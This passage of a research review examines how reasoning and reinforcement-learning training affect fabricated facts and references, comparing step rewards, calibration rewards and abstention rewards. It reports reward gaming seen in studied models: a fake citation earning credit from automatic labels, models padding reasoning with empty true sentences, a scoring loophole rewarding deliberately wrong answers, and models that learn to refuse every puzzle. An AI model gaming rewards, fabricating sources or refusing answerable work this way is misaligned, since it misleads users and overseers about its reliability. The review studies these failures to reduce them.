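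Automatic labels can make this worse. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common way to produce them: a program has the model continue many times from each step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Suppose the correct answer is 140, because a real study by someone else found an increase of 40%. Nearly every continuation that starts after the Smith sentence will reach 140, so the program will label the sentence reliable. Continuations that start before it still have to come up with a percentage and will often get it wrong. The invented source therefore looks like the most useful step, and training with these labels as a reward could make such sentences more common.

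### Whether reasoning training adds factual errors

DeepSeek built the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from its DeepSeek-V3 models, so the two are convenient to compare. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) tested both on three sets of questions meant to expose false statements. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The table gives the percentage of good answers.

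| Test | What it asks for | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | The true one of two answers | 70.6 | 51.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Answers that avoid common falsehoods | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| HalluQA | Truthful answers in Chinese | 59.1 | 51.1 |
| SimpleQA | A short fact | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| TriviaQA | A short fact | 76.8 | 79.0 |

R1 is worse on the first three and better on the last two. Li and Ng conclude that reasoning training leads to dramatically more hallucination, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4o on all three of their tests, for example by 70.2% to 62.6% on HaluEval-QA. Yao and colleagues note, however, that OpenAI observed more hallucination in its later reasoning model o3 than in o1. Comparing one pair of models therefore can't settle whether reasoning training increases hallucination.

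Yao and colleagues think the result depends on how the model is trained. In the full procedure, developers first fine-tune the model on long worked examples of reasoning, then use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some developers skip the first stage, while others skip the second and only fine-tune on text written by a stronger reasoning model.

| Training | Model after training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
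|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
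| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models that had both stages improved on both tests. The others mostly got worse, some by a lot. The pattern is clear, but the baselines mostly differ. Three of the four models with both stages are compared with a version already tuned to follow instructions, while all three models with only reinforcement learning are compared with a raw pretrained model. Large companies also use both stages for their flagship models, which probably get better data and more care in other ways.

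MiMo's fall from 45.4% to 15.5% may partly reflect faulty reasoning rather than lost facts. Yao and colleagues found that partly trained models often repeated the same flawed idea in new words, or reasoned their way to one answer and then gave another. They also looked at how much training had changed the parameters and concluded that forgetting could not be the whole explanation.

A more basic limitation is that their figures count right answers, whereas the number of false statements is what matters for invented references. R1 might have got more questions right and also more wrong because it declined less often, as o4-mini did in OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5-mini. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which reinforcement learning made models less willing to abstain, even on questions with no answer.

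Reasoning seems to help a little with recalling simple facts. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without written reasoning, using the same parameters. With reasoning, its score rose from 5.8% to 6.7% on SimpleQA and from 61.1% to 65.1% on TriviaQA. The gain in valid references from GPT-5.5 at high effort looks like the same effect in a newer model. But the effect is not dependable. Hu and colleagues also cite work in which longer reasoning did not reliably improve factual accuracy, and they describe Li and Ng's dispute with Yao and colleagues as unresolved.

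### Why outcome rewards might cause false statements

Li and Ng looked at 200 HaluEval-QA questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong. Most of R1's errors came from a mistake in its reasoning. In the next largest group, R1 reasoned soundly but then gave the wrong answer. Li and Ng did not examine the questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong, so their analysis doesn't show how many of V3's errors R1 fixed.

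Li and Ng offer three theoretical reasons why outcome rewards could be to blame. The first is noise. If a model answers correctly with probability p, and each correct answer changes the parameters by an amount v, then the average change is p × v and the variance is p(1 − p) × v². This variance is largest at p = 0.5, although Li and Ng call it extremely high when p is small. The variance divided by the square of the average does grow as p shrinks. It equals (1 − p)/p, which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 99 at p = 0.01. So training on hard questions is unstable, but that explains slow learning better than it explains false statements.

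The second reason is that a model has to keep trying varied answers to find the ones that earn a reward, and this randomness produces errors. This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' report that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make a model's output less varied.

The third is more convincing. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time never earns a reward, so it gets no signal to change. Outcome rewards would therefore not correct the errors that Kim and colleagues call confabulations. This explains why such errors survive training but not why there would be more of them. The incentive to guess, described in the first section, still seems the simplest explanation for an increase.

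### Scoring each sentence against evidence

Li and Ng's remedy is called Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization, or FSPO. It needs a passage of evidence for each training question. A separate model compares every sentence of the written reasoning with the passage and gives it 1 if the passage supports it, −1 if the passage contradicts it and 0 if the passage is silent. The reward for the whole answer is

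reward = 1 or 0 for the final answer + average sentence score

The model writes eight answers to each question. As in GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training ordinarily gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it also reinforces any false sentences in a good answer. FSPO flips the sign of the advantage for tokens in false sentences of good answers and in true sentences of bad ones. For example, tokens in a false sentence get −1.2 if the answer's advantage is 1.2, and tokens in a true sentence get 0.8 if the answer's advantage is −0.8.

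| The evidence | Credit in the better answer | Credit in the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the sentence | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Is silent | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Contradicts the sentence | −1.2 | −0.8 |

The middle row matters most for references. If the evidence about the cycle lane never mentions Smith (2014), the Smith sentence scores 0 and shares the credit given to the whole answer. If the answer happens to be right, training will therefore make the fake citation more probable. The sentence does lower the reward slightly, because it dilutes the average. A right answer with four supported sentences earns 1 + 4/4 = 2, and adding either the Smith sentence or a harmless remark lowers that to 1 + 4/5 = 1.8.

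Li and Ng trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on about 8,000 mathematics problems, which used ordinary outcome rewards, and 2,000 questions with Wikipedia passages. Qwen2.5-7B-Base had the best result.

| Test | Before | After FSPO |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | 48.0 | 83.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 38.2 | 58.4 |
| HalluQA | 39.5 | 52.0 |
| MATH-500 | 35.7 | 75.5 |

### How much of the gain is real

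The 35-point gain on HaluEval-QA looks suspiciously large. After training, this small model beat DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and o1 on the test, though it is unlikely to know more than they do.

The test may simply have resembled the training data. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) built its questions from the training set of HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. FSPO's 2,000 questions came from HotpotQA and a similar collection, with about 1,120 from HotpotQA, judging by the sizes of the two pools. Even if all of these were among the 10,000 test questions, they would make up only 11% of the test, so memorised answers could account for at most 11 of the 35 points. Practice with the style of question could account for more. Consistent with this, the gains were smaller on TruthfulQA and HalluQA, whose questions come from other sources. Li and Ng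 also found that results on HaluEval-QA improved with up to 2,000 factual training questions but were mediocre with 4,000 or 8,000, which would be odd if the training taught the model to be more factual in general.

The low scores of some untrained models are suspicious as well. On a choice between two answers, a model that knows nothing should get about 50%. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 11.6% and R1-Distill-Llama-8B got 14.6%. Either they preferred the false answer with remarkable consistency, or they often failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read. In the second case

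score = share of readable answers × share of those that are right

and a model that guesses at random would score 11.6% if only 23% of its answers were readable. Li and Ng's own list of error causes includes incomplete output and answers that do not match the expected text. There is a clear precedent in Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, where a small Qwen model fell below 50% on a yes-or-no task because it kept getting the output format wrong.

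Formatting could in principle explain FSPO's whole gain. If the untrained Qwen model gave a readable answer 58% of the time and was right in 83% of those cases, it would score 48%. But that would mean it was already better than V3 before training, so formatting probably explains only part of the gain. The fairest comparison is with a copy trained on the same data with only outcome rewards. FSPO stayed ahead of that copy throughout training, but Li and Ng show this only as curves and mostly discuss the gain over the untrained model.

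### Faithfulness rewards for small models

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, tested FSPO again alongside their own method, FaithRL. Their models answer from a passage in the prompt, so the errors are claims the passage does not support, and memory should matter much less. The table gives the share of answers that a judge model rated faithful to the passage, averaged across five sets of questions.

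| Model | Before training | Outcome rewards | FSPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 | 77.3 | 69.5 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 | 81.8 | 90.2 | 91.5 |

FSPO barely changed the two Qwen3 models, and on the first model plain outcome rewards beat it by almost eight points. However, FSPO avoided the damage that outcome rewards did to Qwen3-1.7B. It also made the first model's answers more accurate, while outcome rewards made them less accurate. FSPO is useful, but far less impressive than the HaluEval-QA result suggests.

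FaithRL also scores each sentence. When it finds an unfaithful one, it cuts the reasoning off there and has the model continue again from the last good sentence. If the original continuation earns −1 and the new one earns 1, the shared opening gets their average, 0, and training makes the new ending more likely and the original less likely. Most of the benefit seems to come from these new continuations. Without them, the first model's faithfulness was 67.2%, compared with 66.2% before any training. Nie and colleagues did not report a test of the new continuations without sentence scores, so the benefit may depend on using both.

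Models also learned to write true sentences that added nothing, because the sentence scores rewarded each one. Nie and colleagues had to penalize sentences that closely repeated earlier ones.

Their strongest evidence against outcome rewards comes from a set of questions about news articles. As outcome training went on, the answers became more faithful, but the written reasoning became less so. The first model's answers were faithful 67.4% of the time, but only 6% of its reasoning was free of unsupported sentences. Anyone who reads the reasoning to find out where an answer came from would be worse off after this training.

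### Rewards for facts and rewards for refusing

A method called KnowRL comes closer to the problem of missing knowledge, because its test questions come without a passage. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, break the model's reasoning into single factual claims and have GPT-4o-mini check each against a knowledge base. The reward has three parts:

- **Facts:** the share of claims that the knowledge base supports, from 0 to 1.
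- **Format:** 1 for the right layout and −1 otherwise.
- **Answer:** 2 for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.

The third part sets a confidence threshold, much like the penalties OpenAI proposed. Answering earns 3p − 1 points on average, where p is the model's chance of being right. Declining earns 1 point, so answering scores higher on average only if p is above two thirds.

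On 300 SimpleQA questions, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's wrong answers fell from 234 (78.0%) to 173 (57.7%), its refusals rose from 61 (20.3%) to 122 (40.7%), and its right answers stayed at 5. Overall, the model replaced 61 false statements with refusals, which would be a real improvement for a bibliography, but it did not learn or recover any facts.

When Ren and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, the results contradicted their claim that the improvement came from checking facts within the reasoning. The table shows the results for the same model, including those on a Chinese version of SimpleQA.

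| Rewards used | SimpleQA: wrong | SimpleQA: declined | Chinese: wrong | Chinese: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 74.0 | 24.0 | 74.3 | 20.0 |
| Format and facts | 80.7 | 17.3 | 75.3 | 17.3 |
| Format and answer | 60.7 | 37.3 | 41.0 | 55.0 |
| All three | 57.7 | 40.7 | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| All three, but −1 for declining | 78.7 | 20.3 | 84.3 | 8.7 |

Adding the reward for facts to the format reward produced more wrong answers. Adding it to the other two rewards reduced wrong answers by 3 points in English but increased them by 17 in Chinese. Nearly all of the improvement came from rewarding the model for declining to answer. When declining scored −1 instead, answering had a higher expected reward whenever the model had any chance of being right, and the model went back to guessing. Rewards that concern confidence and refusal more generally belong with the experiments on calibration.

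The reward for facts seemed to help with reasoning. The model trained on format and facts scored highest of the five on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with 47.5% against 40.9% before training. It also tied for the highest score on a 30-question mathematics competition. These are single runs, so the differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that any transfer was from facts to reasoning, not from reasoning to facts.

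Ren and colleagues also point out that wrong answers fell in Chinese, from 68.3% to 58.3%, even though their knowledge base was mostly in English. They see this as a general habit of verification, but it looks more like a general habit of declining to answer, since right answers hardly changed in Chinese either. In both cases, the training transferred across languages for one kind of error.

### When the reward teaches a model to give up

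Outcome rewards do not always lead to guessing. Liu and colleagues wrote puzzles about the prices of dishes, such as "2 beef burritos cost 12 dollars less than 2 crab cakes". The model has to combine several equations to find one price. They removed a necessary equation from half of the puzzles, making "Unknown" the right answer. The prompt contains everything the model needs, so the only possible errors are in reasoning.

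Three small models trained with outcome rewards all ended up answering "Unknown" to every puzzle, so they were right on 100% of the unsolvable puzzles and 0% of the solvable ones. The models almost never solved a puzzle at the start, so "Unknown" was the only answer that earned a reward. Once all the sampled answers to a question are the same, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and learning stops.

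Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding a correct worked solution to each group of sampled answers, so that the model always had a better answer to learn from. Qwen3-1.7B then got 99.3% of both the solvable and the unsolvable puzzles right. The other two models still solved fewer than 40% of the solvable ones. Starting with easier puzzles also worked for two of the three models.

So the same type of reward can produce a model that guesses at everything or one that refuses everything, depending on which behavior happens to earn rewards early in training. A developer who saw fewer false statements after reasoning training would need to check that the model could still answer the questions it used to get right.

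### What a step reward for references would need

These methods could be reused for references by checking each citation against a catalogue. FSPO leaves a sentence's credit unchanged when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it, so it would need a rule that lowers the credit when a cited paper isn't in the catalogue. KnowRL already lowers the score for any unsupported claim, but it would penalize a real paper missing from the catalogue as much as an invented one. Models might also learn to cite the same few famous papers everywhere, much as Nie and colleagues' models padded their reasoning with safe sentences.

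Testing whether reasoning training itself transfers would take far fewer resources, because the developers of MiMo, GLM-4-Z1-32B and several of the other models that Yao and colleagues tested have released the versions from before and after training. A researcher could ask both versions for references on the same topics, let them stop on their own, and count invented references and refusals separately.

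## Training experiments on calibration and abstention

In the KnowRL experiments, a small model made fewer false statements because a reward taught it to decline to answer, and it learned no new facts. This suggests another way for training to transfer. A model that learns from mathematics when to doubt its answers might also learn to doubt the court cases and references it produces. Several teams have tested part of this idea by training models on mathematics and measuring their confidence on factual questions.

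### Rewarding an honest probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write its reasoning, an answer, and then a number from 0 to 1 for the chance that the answer was right. They judged the number with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950:

Brier score = (stated confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that states 0.9 confidence gets 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

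Suppose an answer really has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 0.9 then gives an average score of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Stating 0.5 gives 0.25, and stating 0.6 gives 0.24, which is the lowest possible. If p is the true chance and q the stated one, the average is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only if q equals p, so the model loses points for overstating or understating its confidence.

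A reward based on the Brier score alone has a loophole, because p(1 − p) is also zero when p is 0. A model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a confidence of 0, and lose nothing. Damani and colleagues close the loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

reward = outcome − (stated confidence − outcome)²

If the model's stated confidence equals the probability p that its answer is correct, the reward averages p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberately wrong one earns nothing. The model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating the true probability that it is correct. Damani and colleagues call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

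Some honest scoring rules fail here. The logarithmic score penalizes a model by −ln of the probability it gave to what happened, and this penalty can grow without limit. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right then averages 0.30 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.61, or −0.31, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores higher, at 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a related failure. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 3% of mathematics questions before training and on about 99% after training with a plain logarithmic or Brier reward. Adjusted versions of the two rewards kept abstention below 1%.

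Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, started from OpenAI's proposed penalties and arrived at the same reward as RLCR. They first gave the model a random confidence threshold with each question and set the penalty to match. The model's refusals hardly depended on the threshold, and it refused too often even when errors carried no penalty. They then had the model state its confidence, q, instead, and averaged a rescaled version of the reward over all thresholds. This gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is RLCR's formula rearranged.

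RLCR gives a model no reason to abstain, because even an answer with a 2% chance of being right earns slightly more than zero on average. When asked for a bibliography, a model trained this way would probably still include doubtful references with low confidence scores, and the user or another program would have to remove them.

### Two measures that can disagree

Researchers mostly judge stated confidence by two measures, expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC. To calculate ECE, they sort answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten, and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and a perfect score is 0. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is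 no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means every correct answer has a higher stated confidence than every wrong one.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets four right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for every answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 for the four right answers, 0.85 for the six wrong ones | 0.53 | 1.00 |

The ECE improves to perfect between the first row and the second, but a user still can't tell which answers are wrong. In the third row the confidence scores are far too high, yet a cut-off at 0.9 would remove every error. A developer needs a good AUROC to filter out invented references, and a low ECE helps with choosing the cut-off.

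When Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. Before training, the model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its answers, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce numbers that a model writes. So before applying RLCR, they fine-tuned the model on examples from the whole range of confidence. On eight test sets outside mathematics, fine-tuning alone lowered ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. Adding RLCR afterwards brought ECE down to 0.18 and AUROC up to 0.71.

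### From mathematics to factual questions

Damani and colleagues trained one model on 15,000 mathematics problems and tested it on five other datasets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA. RLCR lowered the average ECE from 0.45 to 0.25 and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.60. Ordinary outcome rewards raised ECE to 0.49 and left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.52.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, had models state their confidence before any reasoning and again after answering. Training compared the first number with the model's success rate over several attempts at the same question, and the second with whether that particular answer was right. They trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems, then tested the confidence stated after answering on other subjects.

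| Test and model size | ECE before | ECE, outcome rewards | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC before | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, 7B | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| GPQA, 30B | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, 7B | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| TriviaQA, 30B | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA, 7B | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |
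| SimpleQA, 30B | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 |

CALIBER lowered ECE in all six comparisons, even though the training included no factual questions. AUROC rose in five, the exception being the small model on GPQA, which became less confident overall but no better at spotting its errors. Outcome rewards alone raised ECE every time, so ordinary training in mathematics made these models more overconfident about other subjects.

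Finlay and colleagues treat SimpleQA separately because it is much further from the training problems and all the models got only about 5% of it right. That is about 216 questions, so AUROC depends on few right answers. Low accuracy also makes a good ECE easy to get, since a model that gave 0.05 confidence to every answer would score almost perfectly. If the small model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell from about 77% to 35%, which is a large improvement but still seven times its accuracy. References may be closer to SimpleQA than to TriviaQA, given that GPT-4.1 got only 15 of Niimi's 100 references completely right.

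The choice of training target mattered far more on new subjects than on mathematics. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets for the two numbers, the small model's ECE hardly changed in mathematics (0.024, compared with 0.028) but rose from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA. Tests in mathematics alone would not have revealed this increase.

Wu and colleagues also tested transfer from mathematics to SimpleQA, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, while accuracy fell from 6.2% to 5.8%. They also calculated the share of correct decisions, meaning right answers given or wrong answers withheld, if the model withheld every answer with a confidence below 0.5. That share rose from 14% to 54%.

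That still leaves 46% of decisions wrong. At most 5.8 points of that can be right answers the model withheld, so it still gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.5 to between 40% and 46% of the questions. Before training, it did so for between 80% and 86%. Training on mathematics alone roughly halved the confident factual errors without adding any knowledge.

Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill separate from factual knowledge, and the result supports this. Their claim that the small model rivals Gemini 2.5 Pro needs qualification. Both made the correct decision on about 55% of the questions, but Gemini did so by answering 54.5% correctly and almost never abstaining.

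### A separate network that predicts errors

In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small separate network, CoCal, to predict whether a model's answer was right from the model's internal numbers. They saved those numbers, and whether each answer was right, while Qwen3-8B learned mathematics through outcome rewards. They did not train Qwen3-8B itself to state its confidence.

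On five sets of factual questions, one version of CoCal had an ECE of 0.104, compared with 0.354 for a model trained with RLCR. Another version had an AUROC of 0.726, compared with 0.666. The underlying model answered 31.2% of the questions correctly before training in mathematics and 31.1% after, so again only its confidence estimates improved.

CoCal learned from mathematics and also worked on factual questions, which is important evidence on whether errors share an internal signal. Obeso and colleagues had already shown transfer in the opposite direction, with a detector trained on invented items that could flag wrong answers in mathematics. Ni and colleagues did not test CoCal on references. A method that compares several answers to the same question was slightly better at ranking (AUROC 0.739) and required no training, but it needed ten answers and its confidence estimates were much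 too high (ECE 0.322).

An identical network trained only on the finished model's answers also did worse than CoCal, with an ECE of 0.176 on the factual questions. Ni and colleagues suggest that the errors a model makes early in training are useful examples that become rare as it improves.

### How similar the tasks need to be

A method for estimating confidence that is trained on one set of questions does not transfer equally well to all others. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) studied agents, which are models that work in several steps and use tools. They trained a simple formula to predict whether a run would succeed from 48 measurements of the model's token probabilities. The table compares a formula trained on a different set of questions with one trained directly on the target set.

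| Trained on | Tested on | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained directly | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

SimpleQA and HotpotQA both consist of factual questions, and the formula carried over without loss. It did much worse on GPQA, which requires long scientific reasoning. Zhang and colleagues think the formula transferred to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, because both have short answers. If so, a formula trained on short answers would be difficult to transfer to a long list of references.

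In the last row, the transferred formula ranked answers to HLE, a collection of very hard expert questions, just as well as the formula trained on HLE. Only the overall level of its confidence scores was wrong, probably because the agent fails far more often on HLE than on MMLU-Pro. The same could happen with references. A cut-off that works for famous papers could let through many fakes in a field the model knows less well, even if the model still ranks its references sensibly.

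*The Illusion of Certainty*, by Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), examines distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher was a copy of the same model that was also given extra information, such as a worked solution. The student learned the teacher's certainty without having that information. After this training on tool use, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence averaged 0.996, but it was right 68% of the time. Training on bibliographies that people wrote with the sources in front of them could plausibly teach a model the same misplaced certainty, although the experiments did not include any bibliographies.

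The proposed remedy replaces the teacher's confidence with the share of the student's own attempts that succeed. When the researchers trained on tool use and tested on chemistry, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.358 with the remedy and 0.599 without it. Further training on chemistry with the remedy still lowered ECE substantially, to 0.126. *CalibraRL* (2026), a similar method for systems that look up documents, also transferred unevenly from one set of questions to another.

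Training for calibration can make a model worse at the task. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR lowered accuracy in mathematics by only 0.2 points compared with outcome rewards, but Ni and colleagues measured a loss of 9.9 points with a different model. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They prove that, in an overconfident model whose confidence rises with correctness, the change that most improves accuracy conflicts with the change that most improves calibration. Their remedy applies the accuracy reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence. In Ni and colleagues' comparison, it reduced the loss to 5.0 points.

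### Rewards for declining to answer

Abstention training lets the model decide whether to answer. *TruthRL* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. By the same arithmetic as for KnowRL, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the chance of being right is above 0.5. That threshold is lenient for a bibliography, because it would allow references that are almost as likely to be fake as real.

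A two-way reward scored declining the same as a wrong answer, and abstention quickly fell to nearly zero. The three-way reward kept abstention at a meaningful level, and made it more common on questions where no sampled answer was right and less common where at least one was.

*KARL* (2026) identifies a risk in this design. Suppose a model samples eight responses to a question, of which seven are wrong and one is a refusal. If a wrong answer earns −1 and a refusal earns 0, GRPO gives the refusal an advantage of about 2.6. If the refusal earned −0.99 instead, its advantage would be the same, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. Lowering the reward for refusing therefore does not weaken the incentive to refuse in such groups. Early in training, when most answers are wrong, this can lead a model to refuse so often that it stops improving at the task.

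The choice of training questions can have a similar effect. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents with different shares of unanswerable questions. Agents trained with none got 47.2% of the test questions right, declined 0.5% and got about 52% wrong. With a 30% share, agents declined 52.2% and got only about 17% wrong, but right answers also fell, to 30.5%, so the agents lost about one right answer for every two wrong answers they avoided. With a 10% share, wrong answers fell only to about 46%, but right answers rose slightly, to 48.3%.

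*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that moderate rewards for declining to answer could considerably reduce wrong answers without severe losses, particularly in larger models.

### What reasoning training does to abstention

Rewarding correct answers in mathematics may make a model guess more elsewhere, as the first section suggested. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the missing measurements, from tests of 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones.

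*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) studies this side effect with mathematics problems that look ordinary but have no answer. These were made by, for example, deleting a necessary condition, making one vague or adding one that conflicts with real life. In the ticket example, the user might ask for the total cost without giving the price. The dataset is also used to train models to notice such gaps.

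Models may already detect some questions they can't answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but often fail to state this in their answers. Kim and colleagues found that permitting models to answer "I don't know" was enough to produce many admissions of ignorance.

These results are a reason to worry about fabricated references, but they don't measure fabrication directly. If a problem leaves out a price needed to solve it, a model can find the fault by reading the problem. A request for five papers on step rewards has no such fault, so the model would have to notice that it doesn't know five. Practice with faulty problems might not help it do that.

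### Asking a model about its own references

A reference gives a model more to check than a short answer does, because the model can answer further questions about it. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, 2023) uses such questions to look for fake references without a catalogue. A direct question might ask whether the work exists. An indirect question asks for a detail, such as who wrote the work, to see whether the model's answers agree.

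Agrawal found that models, including GPT-4, often gave inconsistent authors for invented references and often recalled the correct authors for real ones. For example, a model might attribute the made-up article "Stepwise Rewards and Truthful Recall" to Harlan and Osei in one conversation and to two other people in the next, but it should name Lightman each time for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The models therefore had some usable information about which references were fake, even though they had written them anyway.

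The check could also catch some corrupted references. Claude 3.5 Haiku attributed the ImageNet paper to Karpathy, but it might well name the real authors if asked separately who wrote the paper. The check would miss the error if a model always repeated the same false authors, and it doesn't test whether a source supports the claim.

Agrawal's method needs several extra questions for each reference. A trained model could state its confidence in each reference directly, but most of the methods above give a single confidence for a whole answer. Wu and colleagues trained a model to give a separate confidence for each step of a solution, even though they only knew whether the final answer was right.

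Multiplying the model's confidence scores for the individual steps let it stay overconfident about single steps, since ten steps at 0.8 already multiply to 0.11. Taking the lowest score instead encouraged the model to identify its weakest step. On very hard mathematics problems, the AUROC for single steps rose from 0.62 to 0.74 with multiplication and to 0.79 with the lowest score. A bibliography has no final answer to learn from, but the method could be reused by labelling each reference separately against a catalogue.

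### Ten references and a cut-off

Suppose a model proposes ten references, six correct and four fabricated, and outputs a confidence score for each. A program then removes every reference that scores below 0.75.

| Stated confidence | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Correct | Kept |
| 0.94 | Correct | Kept |
| 0.91 | Correct | Kept |
| 0.86 | Correct | Kept |
| 0.80 | Fabricated | Kept |
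| 0.70 | Correct | Removed |
| 0.55 | Fabricated | Removed |
| 0.40 | Correct | Removed |
| 0.25 | Fabricated | Removed |
| 0.12 | Fabricated | Removed |

Fabricated references fall from four to one, and their share of the list falls from 40% to 20%. Correct references also fall, from six to four. A cut-off can only remove references, so it can't correct a fabricated one or supply a title that the model can't reproduce.

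If the model had output a confidence of 0.6 for every reference, its ECE would have been zero and the program would have removed all ten. The program would have kept all ten if the model had output 0.9 for each.

The ranking in the table is also better than most rankings in the transfer experiments. Its AUROC is 0.875, because the correct reference has the higher confidence in 21 of the 24 pairs of a correct and a fabricated reference. After training on mathematics, the AUROC on the hardest factual questions was closer to 0.7. At an AUROC of 0.7, a cut-off that removes three quarters of the fabricated references also removes nearly half of the correct ones, assuming the confidences of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Claude Opus 4.8 had a similar problem in the audit by Topaz and colleagues, where it declined often but not selectively enough.

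A developer could recover some of the loss by asking for more candidates. If the model proposed 30 references and the program kept only those with a stated confidence above 0.75, the list might contain more than six correct ones, provided the model had stored that many. Damani and colleagues saw a comparable gain on short questions when they sampled several answers and gave more weight to the confident ones. But a longer list gives the model more chances to state a high confidence for a fake reference.

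## Tests of systems that look sources up

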